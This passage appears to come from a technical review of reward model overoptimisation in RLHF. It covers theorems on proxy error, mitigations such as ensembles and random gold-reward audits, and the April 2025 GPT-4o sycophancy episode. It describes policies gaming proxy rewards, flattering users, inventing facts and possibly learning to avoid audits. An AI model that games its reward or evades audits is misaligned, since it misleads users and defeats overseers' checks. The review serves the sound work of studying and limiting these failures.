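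In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine how well a KL penalty limits the effect of such errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They prove that if the reference policy's proxy scores have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

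The idea of the proof is to give a small probability to extremely high scores. In the table, the reference policy exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³, and the new policy does so with probability 10/t.

| t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | Gain in average proxy score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

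The gain stays the same while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 would need a KL divergence of more than 110 nats, by the bound of σ√(2K) from the section on gold-reward experiments.

If the gold reward has a thin tail, a tiny KL divergence can barely raise its average. The policy then has a very high proxy reward but almost the same average gold reward as when it started. However, the theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase the proxy reward and the KL divergence together, which could still improve the gold reward.

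When the error has a thin tail and is independent of the gold score, they conclude that weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit, provided gold scores have no upper bound. Their printed proof assumes the limit it is meant to establish, but a direct argument works if the tails are thin enough. The best KL-regularised policy weights each response by

exp(proxy/β) = exp(gold/β) × exp(error/β).

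Because the error is independent of the gold score, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of gold scores. The policy therefore earns the same gold reward as one trained on the gold reward with the same β. The error only adds KL divergence that doesn't increase the gold reward.

Here the error must be independent of the gold score, not just average zero at every gold score. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the proxy is noisy for responses with gold scores between −1 and 1 and exact for all others. The highest proxy scores then nearly all belong to mediocre responses with large errors. The paper gives the limit of the expected gold score as 0, but it is actually 1, the top of the noisy range. With either limit, selecting harder on the proxy eventually stops improving the expected gold score.

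To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Giving the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results suggest thin tails, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Since Gao and colleagues still measured a decline, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality and that many of the most overrated responses are bad.

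### Low average error and poor coverage

A reward model can be almost perfect on average and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose one response is worth 0 and all others are worth 0.5, and the reference policy produces the worthless one with probability 1 in 10,000. The reward model scores that response 1 and every other response correctly. Its average squared error over the reference policy's responses is 0.0001, yet the policy that maximises its score always produces the worthless response.

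Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, relate this risk to coverage, which depends on how probable a policy's responses are under the reference policy. For a given policy, let C be the average, over its own responses, of

(probability under this policy / probability under the reference policy).

A smaller C means better coverage. If ε² is the average squared error under the reference policy, the average size of the error under the new policy is at most √(C × ε²). This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product (here, the probability ratio times the error) using the average squares of its factors. In the example, C is 10,000, so the bound is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, which equals the error on the worthless response.

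Good responses can also be rare, and a flawed proxy may not distinguish them from bad ones. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method falls short of a good policy by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²), where C is now the coverage of that good policy. This shortfall comes from missing information about the reward, so more computation cannot remove it.

For best-of-n, their upper bound on the shortfall has two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these are

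C/n + √(n × ε²).

The first part shrinks as n grows because the draws are more likely to include a response as good as the good policy's. The second part grows because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as probable, so its own coverage ratio can reach n. In the example, best-of-100 returns the worthless response about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns it about 63%.

With the best choice of n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the ideal is ε. For ε = 0.001, that is roughly 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n matches the ideal rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if the good policy's probability for every response is at most a fixed multiple of the reference policy's. Bounding only the average ratio of these probabilities is not enough, because a few responses may still have very large ratios.

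### Chi-squared and KL penalties

The chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is C − 1. It penalises rare responses far more heavily than the KL divergence does, because it uses the average probability ratio, while the KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. A policy that keeps the better half of the reference policy's responses has a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.69. A policy that always gives one response that the reference policy gives one time in 10,000 has a chi-squared divergence of 9,999 and a KL divergence of 9.2. The two policies in the heavy-tail table have tiny KL divergences but chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million.

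The two penalties also lead to different optimal policies. The chi-squared penalty that Huang and colleagues use, which is half the usual divergence, replaces the weight exp(r/β) with

(r − λ)/β, or 0 if that is negative,

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the chi-squared optimum gives 67%, 33% and 0%, compared with 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% under KL.

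The optimal policies are fairly similar for ordinary scores but differ greatly when a rare response is badly overrated. Overrating a response by 10 points at β = 1 multiplies its odds by about 22,000 under KL. Under chi-squared, it adds at most 10 to the probability ratio, so a one-in-10,000 response gains at most about 0.1 percentage points. Huang and colleagues prove that the chi-squared policy achieves the ideal rate with the right β, but choosing that β requires knowing both ε and C.

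Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a similar guarantee from the correlation r between the proxy and gold rewards under the reference policy. They count it as reward hacking when optimisation leaves the gold reward below the reference policy's. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

gold gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)).

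With r = 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the gold gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. If the proxy gain is 0.5 instead, the bound is −0.125, so the gold reward may have fallen.

To prove this, Laidlaw and colleagues split the standardised proxy into r times the gold reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the gold reward. The proof holds whenever the variance is finite, even if the tail is heavy or the error depends on quality.

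A policy that maximises the right-hand side never does worse than the reference policy, because the reference policy itself gives a bound of 0. But there may be no policy that raises the bound above 0, even when a policy better than the reference exists. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such a case for every correlation between 0 and 1.

In long tasks, the divergence has to compare how often the policies reach each situation as well as how they act there. If a robot's chance of falling off a ledge rises from 1% to 2% per step, its actions hardly change and the KL divergence is only 0.004 nats per step, but its chance of surviving 100 steps falls from 37% to 13%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities, averaged over steps, cannot generally guarantee an improvement with any of the usual divergences. For a chatbot, comparing situations and comparing actions are equivalent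 when training treats each response as a complete task.

### When there are many outcomes to choose from

The number of possible outcomes also matters. In a 2026 analysis by Marklund and colleagues, an agent that optimises an objective over a large set of outcomes produces a catastrophic result with high probability. Aouad and colleagues cite this analysis, and their law for data and KL budgets has a similar set-up.

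Size can have this effect even when the proxy's average error stays the same. If each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being a disaster that the proxy rates above everything else, a search through 1,000 outcomes finds such a disaster about 0.1% of the time. A search through 10 million finds one more than 99.99% of the time.

### Which assumptions do real reward models meet?

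The guarantees differ mainly in what they require someone to bound.

| Result | What must be bounded | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Karwowski and colleagues | Angle between proxy and gold reward | Tested in small simulated tasks |
| Kwa and colleagues | Tail of the error, which must also be independent of quality | Thin-tailed scores in two reward models, but independence is doubtful |
| Huang and colleagues | Average squared error and coverage | Measurable in principle where answers can be checked |
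| Laidlaw and colleagues | Correlation and chi-squared divergence | Positive correlation in five tasks with a known or substitute gold reward |

Laidlaw and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Under a reference policy, they found a positive correlation between the proxy and gold rewards in all five settings they tested. Four were simulations (traffic control, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a small grid world), and the fifth was a language-model task where a larger reward model served as the gold reward. When they optimised the proxy without a penalty, the correlation broke down and the gold reward fell below the reference policy's. This supports their account of how hacking happens, but measuring the correlation requires a gold reward, which developers normally lack.

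Even average error, which seems easier to measure, can be hard to estimate from a sample of the reference policy's responses. In the example, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing the one-in-10,000 response, and the estimated error would then be zero. Human comparisons add another difficulty because developers can infer the size of an error from them only by using a model of how people choose.

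Coverage is easiest to measure for questions with checkable answers. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, a policy that gives only the reference policy's correct answers, in the same relative proportions, has C = 10. High held-out accuracy is weak evidence that a reward model is accurate in regions the data barely cover, such as the space behind the person's head in the robot-feeding experiment.

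## Trials of methods meant to limit overoptimisation

The guarantees in the previous section depend on quantities that developers can rarely measure without the gold reward, so researchers have also tested simpler remedies in experiments. Some change the reward model, before or during the policy's training, and others restrict how hard the policy can optimise it.

### Ensembles of reward models

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among reward models to choose which clips people should compare. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used such disagreement to guard against inflated scores. They trained several reward models and combined the models' scores in one of three ways: the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance. The table applies these rules to invented scores from three models, with λ = 0.5.

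| Response | Gold reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good answer | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Off-topic answer | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| Padded answer | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the good one, because one model's large mistake outweighs two correct scores. The other two rules rank this pair correctly. But all three rules put the padded answer first, since every model overrates it by a similar amount. Using the lowest score also has a drawback, because one model's mistaken low score can cause an excellent answer to be rejected.

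Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, following Gao and colleagues' method. They trained five proxies from the same pretrained language model on the same data, varying only the order of the data and the starting values of the output layer. In some experiments, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

With best-of-n, the ensembles reached gold scores up to about 30% higher than single reward models did when the labels were exact, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Averaging the members' scores still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels, but the two cautious rules did not, even at n = 12,500. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to eliminate it, which noticeably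 lowered the final gold score. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped, but adding a fifth made little difference.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked whether the members of such an ensemble are different enough. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. For two of their three tasks, the reward models learned from human comparisons. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models from different pretraining runs ranked a different answer first out of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, including on responses that the other models scored lower.

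An ensemble of reward models from five pretraining runs worked better than an ensemble from a single run. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest models, the summaries it selected beat the reference policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the single-run ensemble and 85.3% for single reward models on average. A larger reward model trained on the same human data made these comparisons. In reinforcement learning against a single reward model, the larger model's scores often fell while the single model's rose. With ensembles from different pretraining runs, the larger model's scores fell only when the ensemble members were of the smallest size. Evaluation by a language model that had not seen the preference data showed more decline, so the larger reward model probably shared some of the proxy reward models' errors.

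Some failures affected every ensemble. After training against an ensemble, about 50% of the chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, just as all three models rewarded the padded answer.

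A short calculation shows why adding members cannot fix this. If each member's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation c, the error of the mean of k members has variance

s² × (c + (1 − c)/k).

With c = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6 s², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5 s². *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves a similar result for policies. As the ensemble grows, the policy converges to the optimal policy for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

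Coste and colleagues' claim that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation is therefore too strong for human data. They also stopped PPO after 3,000 steps in most runs, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each strength of KL penalty. The longer training gave the policies more opportunity to find errors shared by the reward models in an ensemble.

The scores of pairwise models in an ensemble are also hard to compare, because adding a constant to all of one model's scores for a prompt does not change its predictions. If 10 were added to all of model 2's scores for a prompt, model 2 would never give the lowest score, so it would have no effect on the ensemble's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

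Ensembles need no extra labels, but several reward models have to score every response during policy training. Pretraining each member separately takes far more compute, and few developers could afford it for large models. To reduce the computation, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a measure of uncertainty that needs only one trained reward model.

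### Making one reward model more robust

A reward model usually computes its score by multiplying a list of numbers, the hidden state, by a set of output weights and summing the results. The score therefore depends on both the direction and the length (or norm) of the hidden state, and doubling the length doubles the score. The Bradley–Terry loss always falls as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses widens, and the network can widen this gap by making some hidden states very long. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) identify the resulting spread in norms as the main reason reward models generalise poorly.

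Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch do not sum to zero. Scores of 2, −2, 1 and −1 incur no penalty, but raising the first score to 12 would incur one. The penalty does not directly limit the spread of scores, since 10 and −10 also sum to zero, so the evidence that it reduces extreme scores is mainly experimental.

Hong and colleagues found that the penalty improved accuracy on new responses to training prompts, on new prompts, on responses from new language models, and on new prompts and new models together. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, it raised accuracy on the harder tasks by more than 5%. A policy trained with the resulting reward model wrote answers 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark judged by a language model. The method needs no new labels and almost no extra computation.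 Hong and colleagues use "over-optimization" to mean that a reward model fits its training data but generalises poorly, so their accuracy tests do not show whether a policy's gold reward would eventually fall.

*reWordBench* (2025) addresses a narrower problem, that rewording an input can change the score a reward model gives it. Its training method penalises a reward model for scoring paraphrases differently. The resulting models were also more robust to changes other than paraphrasing, except on safety questions, which the training data did not explicitly cover. A language-model judge preferred the responses obtained with the more robust reward models.

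More detailed labels can also help. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one network both to learn from pairwise choices and to predict separate scores for several attributes of a response. They found that existing defences worked poorly on responses unlike the training data, and that attribute scores helped. Good attribute scores are scarce, but the pairwise data also improved the attribute predictions. With both, a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline. The method requires extra labelling because someone has to score each attribute.

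A more direct approach is to search for overrated responses and lower their scores. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model against a simple procedure that samples several responses and selects among them by their reward. The reward model learns to give the selected responses low scores while still predicting the recorded preferences. This resembles the pessimism of Zhu and colleagues and has the same weakness, since it may also lower the scores of good responses that the data barely cover.

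### New labels between rounds of training

Robust training still relies on comparisons collected before the policy changed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when developers keep collecting new ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. A gold model labels which response is better.
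3. A new reward model trains on the labels.
4. PPO trains a policy on the new reward.

One trial used four rounds, with a small policy (410 million parameters) and even smaller reward models. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

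Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, but it gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first. Using only the newest 1,000 comparisons still gave a large improvement over the first round, so part of the benefit must come from labelling the current policy's responses.

The refitting formula from the previous section, which adds b × d × log k for k rounds, also implies diminishing gains. The logarithm rises by 0.69 from the first round to the second but by only 0.29 from the third to the fourth. The formula matches the experiment only loosely, however, because Gao and colleagues imagined one policy moving steadily away from its starting point, while Wolf and colleagues got their best results by returning the policy to the starting point in every round.

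Without this reset, a policy that had overoptimised in the first round did so again in the second and never recovered, even though the reward model had new data. Its responses had become less varied, so reinforcement learning had a narrower range of responses to learn from. Starting each round from a policy partway between the previous round's starting and final policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

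Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. When each reward model had 70 million parameters, this was no better than using the latest one alone. With 160 million, taking the mean or the lowest score had, by the fourth round, come close to the results of pooling the data.

### R2M: updating the reward model without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a reward model that adapts to the policy without the expense of labelling in every round. The reward model receives the policy's hidden states. A small added network picks out relevant information from these states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the response. The added information gets more weight as training progresses.

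After each policy update, R2M also updates the added network and the output layer, while keeping the rest of the reward model fixed. It trains them on pairs made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treating the higher-scoring one as preferred. The loss combines the Bradley–Terry loss with a term meant to separate scores that have become nearly equal. This second term first divides the scores by their standard deviation, so it affects only their relative spacing and cannot widen the gaps overall. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the same value as 0, 10 and 20.

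The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval 2, with win rates adjusted for the length of the answers.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.9% |
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% |
| Output layer updated, without hidden states | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

The policy's hidden states seem to carry useful information. In a summarisation test, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI, rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. Huang and colleagues report that R2M needed little extra time or memory.

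These results show that R2M trains better policies, but they are only indirect evidence that it limits overoptimisation. The policies moved further from the reference and still won more comparisons, but the researchers did not track a gold reward to see where it would peak. The reward model also produces the labels, so if it scores a padded answer highest, that answer is labelled as preferred and training raises its score further.

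### Random checks against a gold reward

Another option is to use the gold reward for only a small share of the policy's responses. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, borrow the idea from tax audits. They measure both rewards in standard deviations and call the proxy reward minus the gold reward "rent". A response that escapes the audit receives its proxy reward. An audited one receives

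gold reward − F × max(0, rent − τ),

where F sets the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance.

Suppose a response has a proxy reward of 3 and a gold reward of 1, and the tolerance τ is 0.5. Its rent is 3 − 1 = 2, which exceeds the tolerance by 1.5. The audited reward is 1 − 20 × 1.5 = −29 with F = 20, and 1 − 5 × 1.5 = −6.5 with F = 5. If the audit rate is 5% with F = 20 and 20% with F = 5, the expected fine is 1.5 in both cases.

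Wang and colleagues varied the audit rate and F while keeping their product at 1. The policy was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and two 8-billion-parameter reward models together supplied the gold reward. Because the gold reward now influenced training, two other language models judged how often the final policy beat the reference policy. The researchers also ran some common alternatives from the same starting point.

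| Method | Responses audited | Win rate | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proxy reward only | 0% | 66.6% | 424 |
| Random audits, F = 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 479 |
| Random audits, F = 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 416 |
| Random audits, F = 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 504 |
| Random audits, no fine | 5% | 68.0% | 423 |
| Targeted audits, F = 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% | 470 |
| Gold reward only | 100% | 75.7% | 525 |
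| Length penalty | 0% | 60.4% | 152 |
| Lower of two proxies' scores | 0% | 61.4% | 728 |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. On average, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Nearly all of this gain came between 2% and 5%, and raising the rate from 5% to 20% added only half a point. Wang and colleagues suggest that rare fines work badly partly because they are so large that a few responses dominate each update. A higher audit rate also puts more of the gold reward into training. Audits without fines at the 5% rate added only 1.4 points, so most of the gain at that rate probably came from the fines, but there was no such control at 20%.

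Targeted audits checked responses that the proxy scored much higher than a second proxy from another model family did. They had the highest win rate of the partial audits, but each audit helped about as much as a random one at the 5% rate. The researchers had set the score-gap threshold to audit 5% of the reference policy's outputs, but the rate rose to 8.2% as the proxies disagreed more. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold, which might mean the policy was learning to avoid audits. The evidence for this is weak because the interval for the difference from random audits includes zero.

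The judges rated both the length penalty and the two-proxy ensemble worse than no remedy. The result for the ensemble is less certain, because its average gold score was higher than with no remedy (1.78 against 1.67) and its only two training runs differed considerably. It was also a different kind of ensemble from Coste and colleagues' five proxies. Its two proxies shared at least one weakness, since neither could verify facts. Policies trained on one proxy invented details about nonexistent laws, novels, towns and companies in response to at least 97% of test questions, while policies trained on the other often avoided answering factual questions.

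Training the proxy on more data, without any audits, reduced the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward did not match. In best-of-n sampling with n = 64, this share fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 17% with 80,000.

### Stopping at a threshold

If a reward is reliable only up to some score, developers can train the policy to reach that score and no further. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of this method, which it credits to Moskovitz and colleagues. Developers first train several policies without a KL penalty and record the proxy score at which each one's gold reward peaks. To be cautious, they use the lowest of these scores as the target. They then train the final policy to reach this target while staying close to the reference policy.

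The method requires several complete training runs and a gold reward to evaluate them. Changing the reward model or the policy could move the peak, so the target may need to be measured again. Because the target applies to the average score, a policy can still exploit the reward on some prompts while scoring modestly on others.

Stopping training early takes less computation, and Gao and colleagues found that it worked as well as a KL penalty in their experiments, but it is difficult to know when to stop. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes indicators that developers can monitor during training. Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble is a plausible indicator. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, the variance between the models grew about 2.5 times when PPO optimised their mean, but only about 20% when the reward included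 a variance penalty. This indicator would miss any error that all the models share.

### Hedged best-of-n

Soft best-of-n also draws n responses, but it picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), instead of always keeping the highest-scoring one. When λ is 0, all n responses are equally likely to be picked. When λ is very large, the method almost always picks the highest-scoring response, as ordinary best-of-n does.

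*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduced HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing λ. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores, converts the proxy scores into ranks, and searches for the λ at which rank and gold reward are uncorrelated among the responses that the method would select. Favouring higher-ranked responses still raises the average gold reward below that λ, but lowers it above that λ.

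The same paper also proposes best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses (one plus a Poisson-distributed number) and keeps the highest-scoring one. When the proxy scores are evenly spread, the method comes within about 0.007 nats of the optimal KL-regularised policy with the same average proxy reward. HedgeTune can also choose its only tunable setting.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, as selection gets stricter, the gold reward has at most one peak or trough. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded, non-negative gold reward, but that is too general. Suppose a response is good if its proxy score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. Best-of-n returns a good response with probability

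0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, falls to about 5% at n = 40 and climbs to 99% at n = 5,000. If the gold reward itself rises and then falls with proxy rank, there can be only one peak. Otherwise, the algorithm could settle on the wrong point.

In one test, the researchers made the proxy correct for all but the top 5% of responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower gold score. From about n = 50, tuned soft best-of-n achieved roughly 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on a gold model's labels, in some cases with 25% noise. Where the gold reward rose and then fell, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak and avoided the decline. But ordinary best-of-n also does well at its best n, and needs fewer draws if that n is small. When the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, the best choice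 was λ = 0, which means no selection.

### Judges, labels and computation

Most of these tests used a model as the final judge, including those whose reward models learned from human choices.

| Method | Judge of the results | Extra labels | Main extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble (Coste and colleagues) | Gold model | None | Training and running five reward models |
| Ensemble (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Larger reward model and a language model | None | Five pretraining runs, then running five reward models |
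| Sum-to-zero penalty | Gold model, preference benchmarks and a language model | None | Almost none |
| Repeated labelling | Gold model | 1,000 comparisons per round | New reward model and policy each round |
| R2M | Language models | None | Small updates at every step |
| Random audits at 5% | Language models | About 15,000 gold scores | Scoring the audited responses |
| Reward threshold | Gold model | Gold scores throughout several runs | Several complete training runs |
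| Hedged best-of-n | Gold model | Gold scores for one sample | n draws for every answer |

Tests with a gold model also leave out the gap between people's labels and what they want, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. More labelling or more frequent audits could even make a policy exploit that gap more, because they tie the policy more closely to the labels.

Some methods would also be harder than others to run with people in place of the gold model. Repeated labelling needs only comparisons, which people can supply directly. Audits subtract a gold score from a proxy score, so people would have to rate responses on the proxy's scale. At an audit rate of 5%, they would rate about 15,000 responses per training run.

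## Observations of reward models in released systems

Companies that release chatbots have no gold reward for what their users want, rarely release two versions that differ in only one respect, and publish little about how they train them. Outsiders so have to rely on companies' accounts of their own failures, publicly downloadable reward models, and the reports that accompany new models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

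On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

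OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. These include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and incorporated more recent data.

Adding a new reward signal can change which answer scores higher, even if the old signals stay the same. Suppose the original reward scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, and the thumbs reward scores it 2 points below. If the two rewards are weighted 80% and 20%, the correction leads by 0.4 points, but at 60% and 40% it trails by 0.2.

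OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions and later said this was the wrong decision. The user trial counted thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, among other things, so it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better.

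OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It did not say in either statement whether the thumbs signal would return.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI knew from its own records what it had changed and what its tests had found. The rollback gives good evidence that the update caused the behaviour, since the earlier version was more balanced. But the rollback removed every change at once, so it can't show which one was responsible.

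In its second statement, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Its first statement gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

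To find the decisive cause, OpenAI would have had to retrain the update several times, leaving out one change each time, but it published no such comparison. It also did not explain how it turned the clicks into a reward. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the signal may have had little in common with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pairs of answers.

The episode also does not show how often preference rewards go wrong. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and a smaller shift towards flattery in another of them could have gone unnoticed because the release tests did not measure flattery. Companies also have more reason to explain a failure once users complain about it.

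### When preference training favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues derived the condition, described earlier, under which weak optimisation makes a model agree with more false beliefs: agreeing responses must have a higher average reward than correcting ones. They also trace this gap back to the annotators. Take every pairing of an agreeing response with a correcting one, and let P be the share of people who prefer the agreeing response. The measure of bias is the average of

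log(P / (1 − P)).

If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and the data are unlimited, this average equals the gap in reward. If the model fits only approximately, a positive bias that is large enough compared with the model's errors still implies a positive gap.

Corrections can receive a higher average reward than agreement even when annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 60% of people prefer an agreeing response to each of nine ordinary corrections, but only 1% prefer it to a tenth, excellent one. Agreement then wins 54% of the comparisons, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, because its large loss to the excellent correction outweighs its nine narrow wins.

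Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the model's first one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

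The second result is close to what the theory guarantees, because the researchers used reward scores both to group the prompts and to select the responses. It is still useful evidence, because the gap measured on one model's responses predicted the outcome for another model's. The 30–40% figure applies to questions written to tempt a model into agreeing, with responses written to specification, so it is not the share of ordinary conversations in which training would increase sycophancy. The experiment started from reward models that were already trained and did not measure the bias of the people whose choices had trained them.

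Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may prefer agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as with thumbs-up buttons. The researchers did not test this conjecture.

Preference training does not always increase sycophancy. In the experiments on random audits described earlier, Wang and colleagues also asked their models 300 factual questions, with and without a suggested answer. Their two proxy reward models scored responses that followed a wrong suggestion about the same as responses that did not, though the gold reward was much lower for responses that followed it. After reinforcement learning, suggestions influenced the policies' answers about as much as before. This fits the condition on average reward, because a proxy that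 neither penalises nor rewards an error gives the policy no incentive to make it more often.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its original rate. With β as the price of KL divergence, it is

β × log(average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses / average of exp(r/β) over correcting responses),

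or zero if this is negative. If every agreeing response scores 0.5 above every correcting one, for example, the penalty is 0.5. They did not test it in training. It needs a program that can reliably detect agreement, and a policy might learn to exploit that program's mistakes as well.

### Scoring every one-word answer

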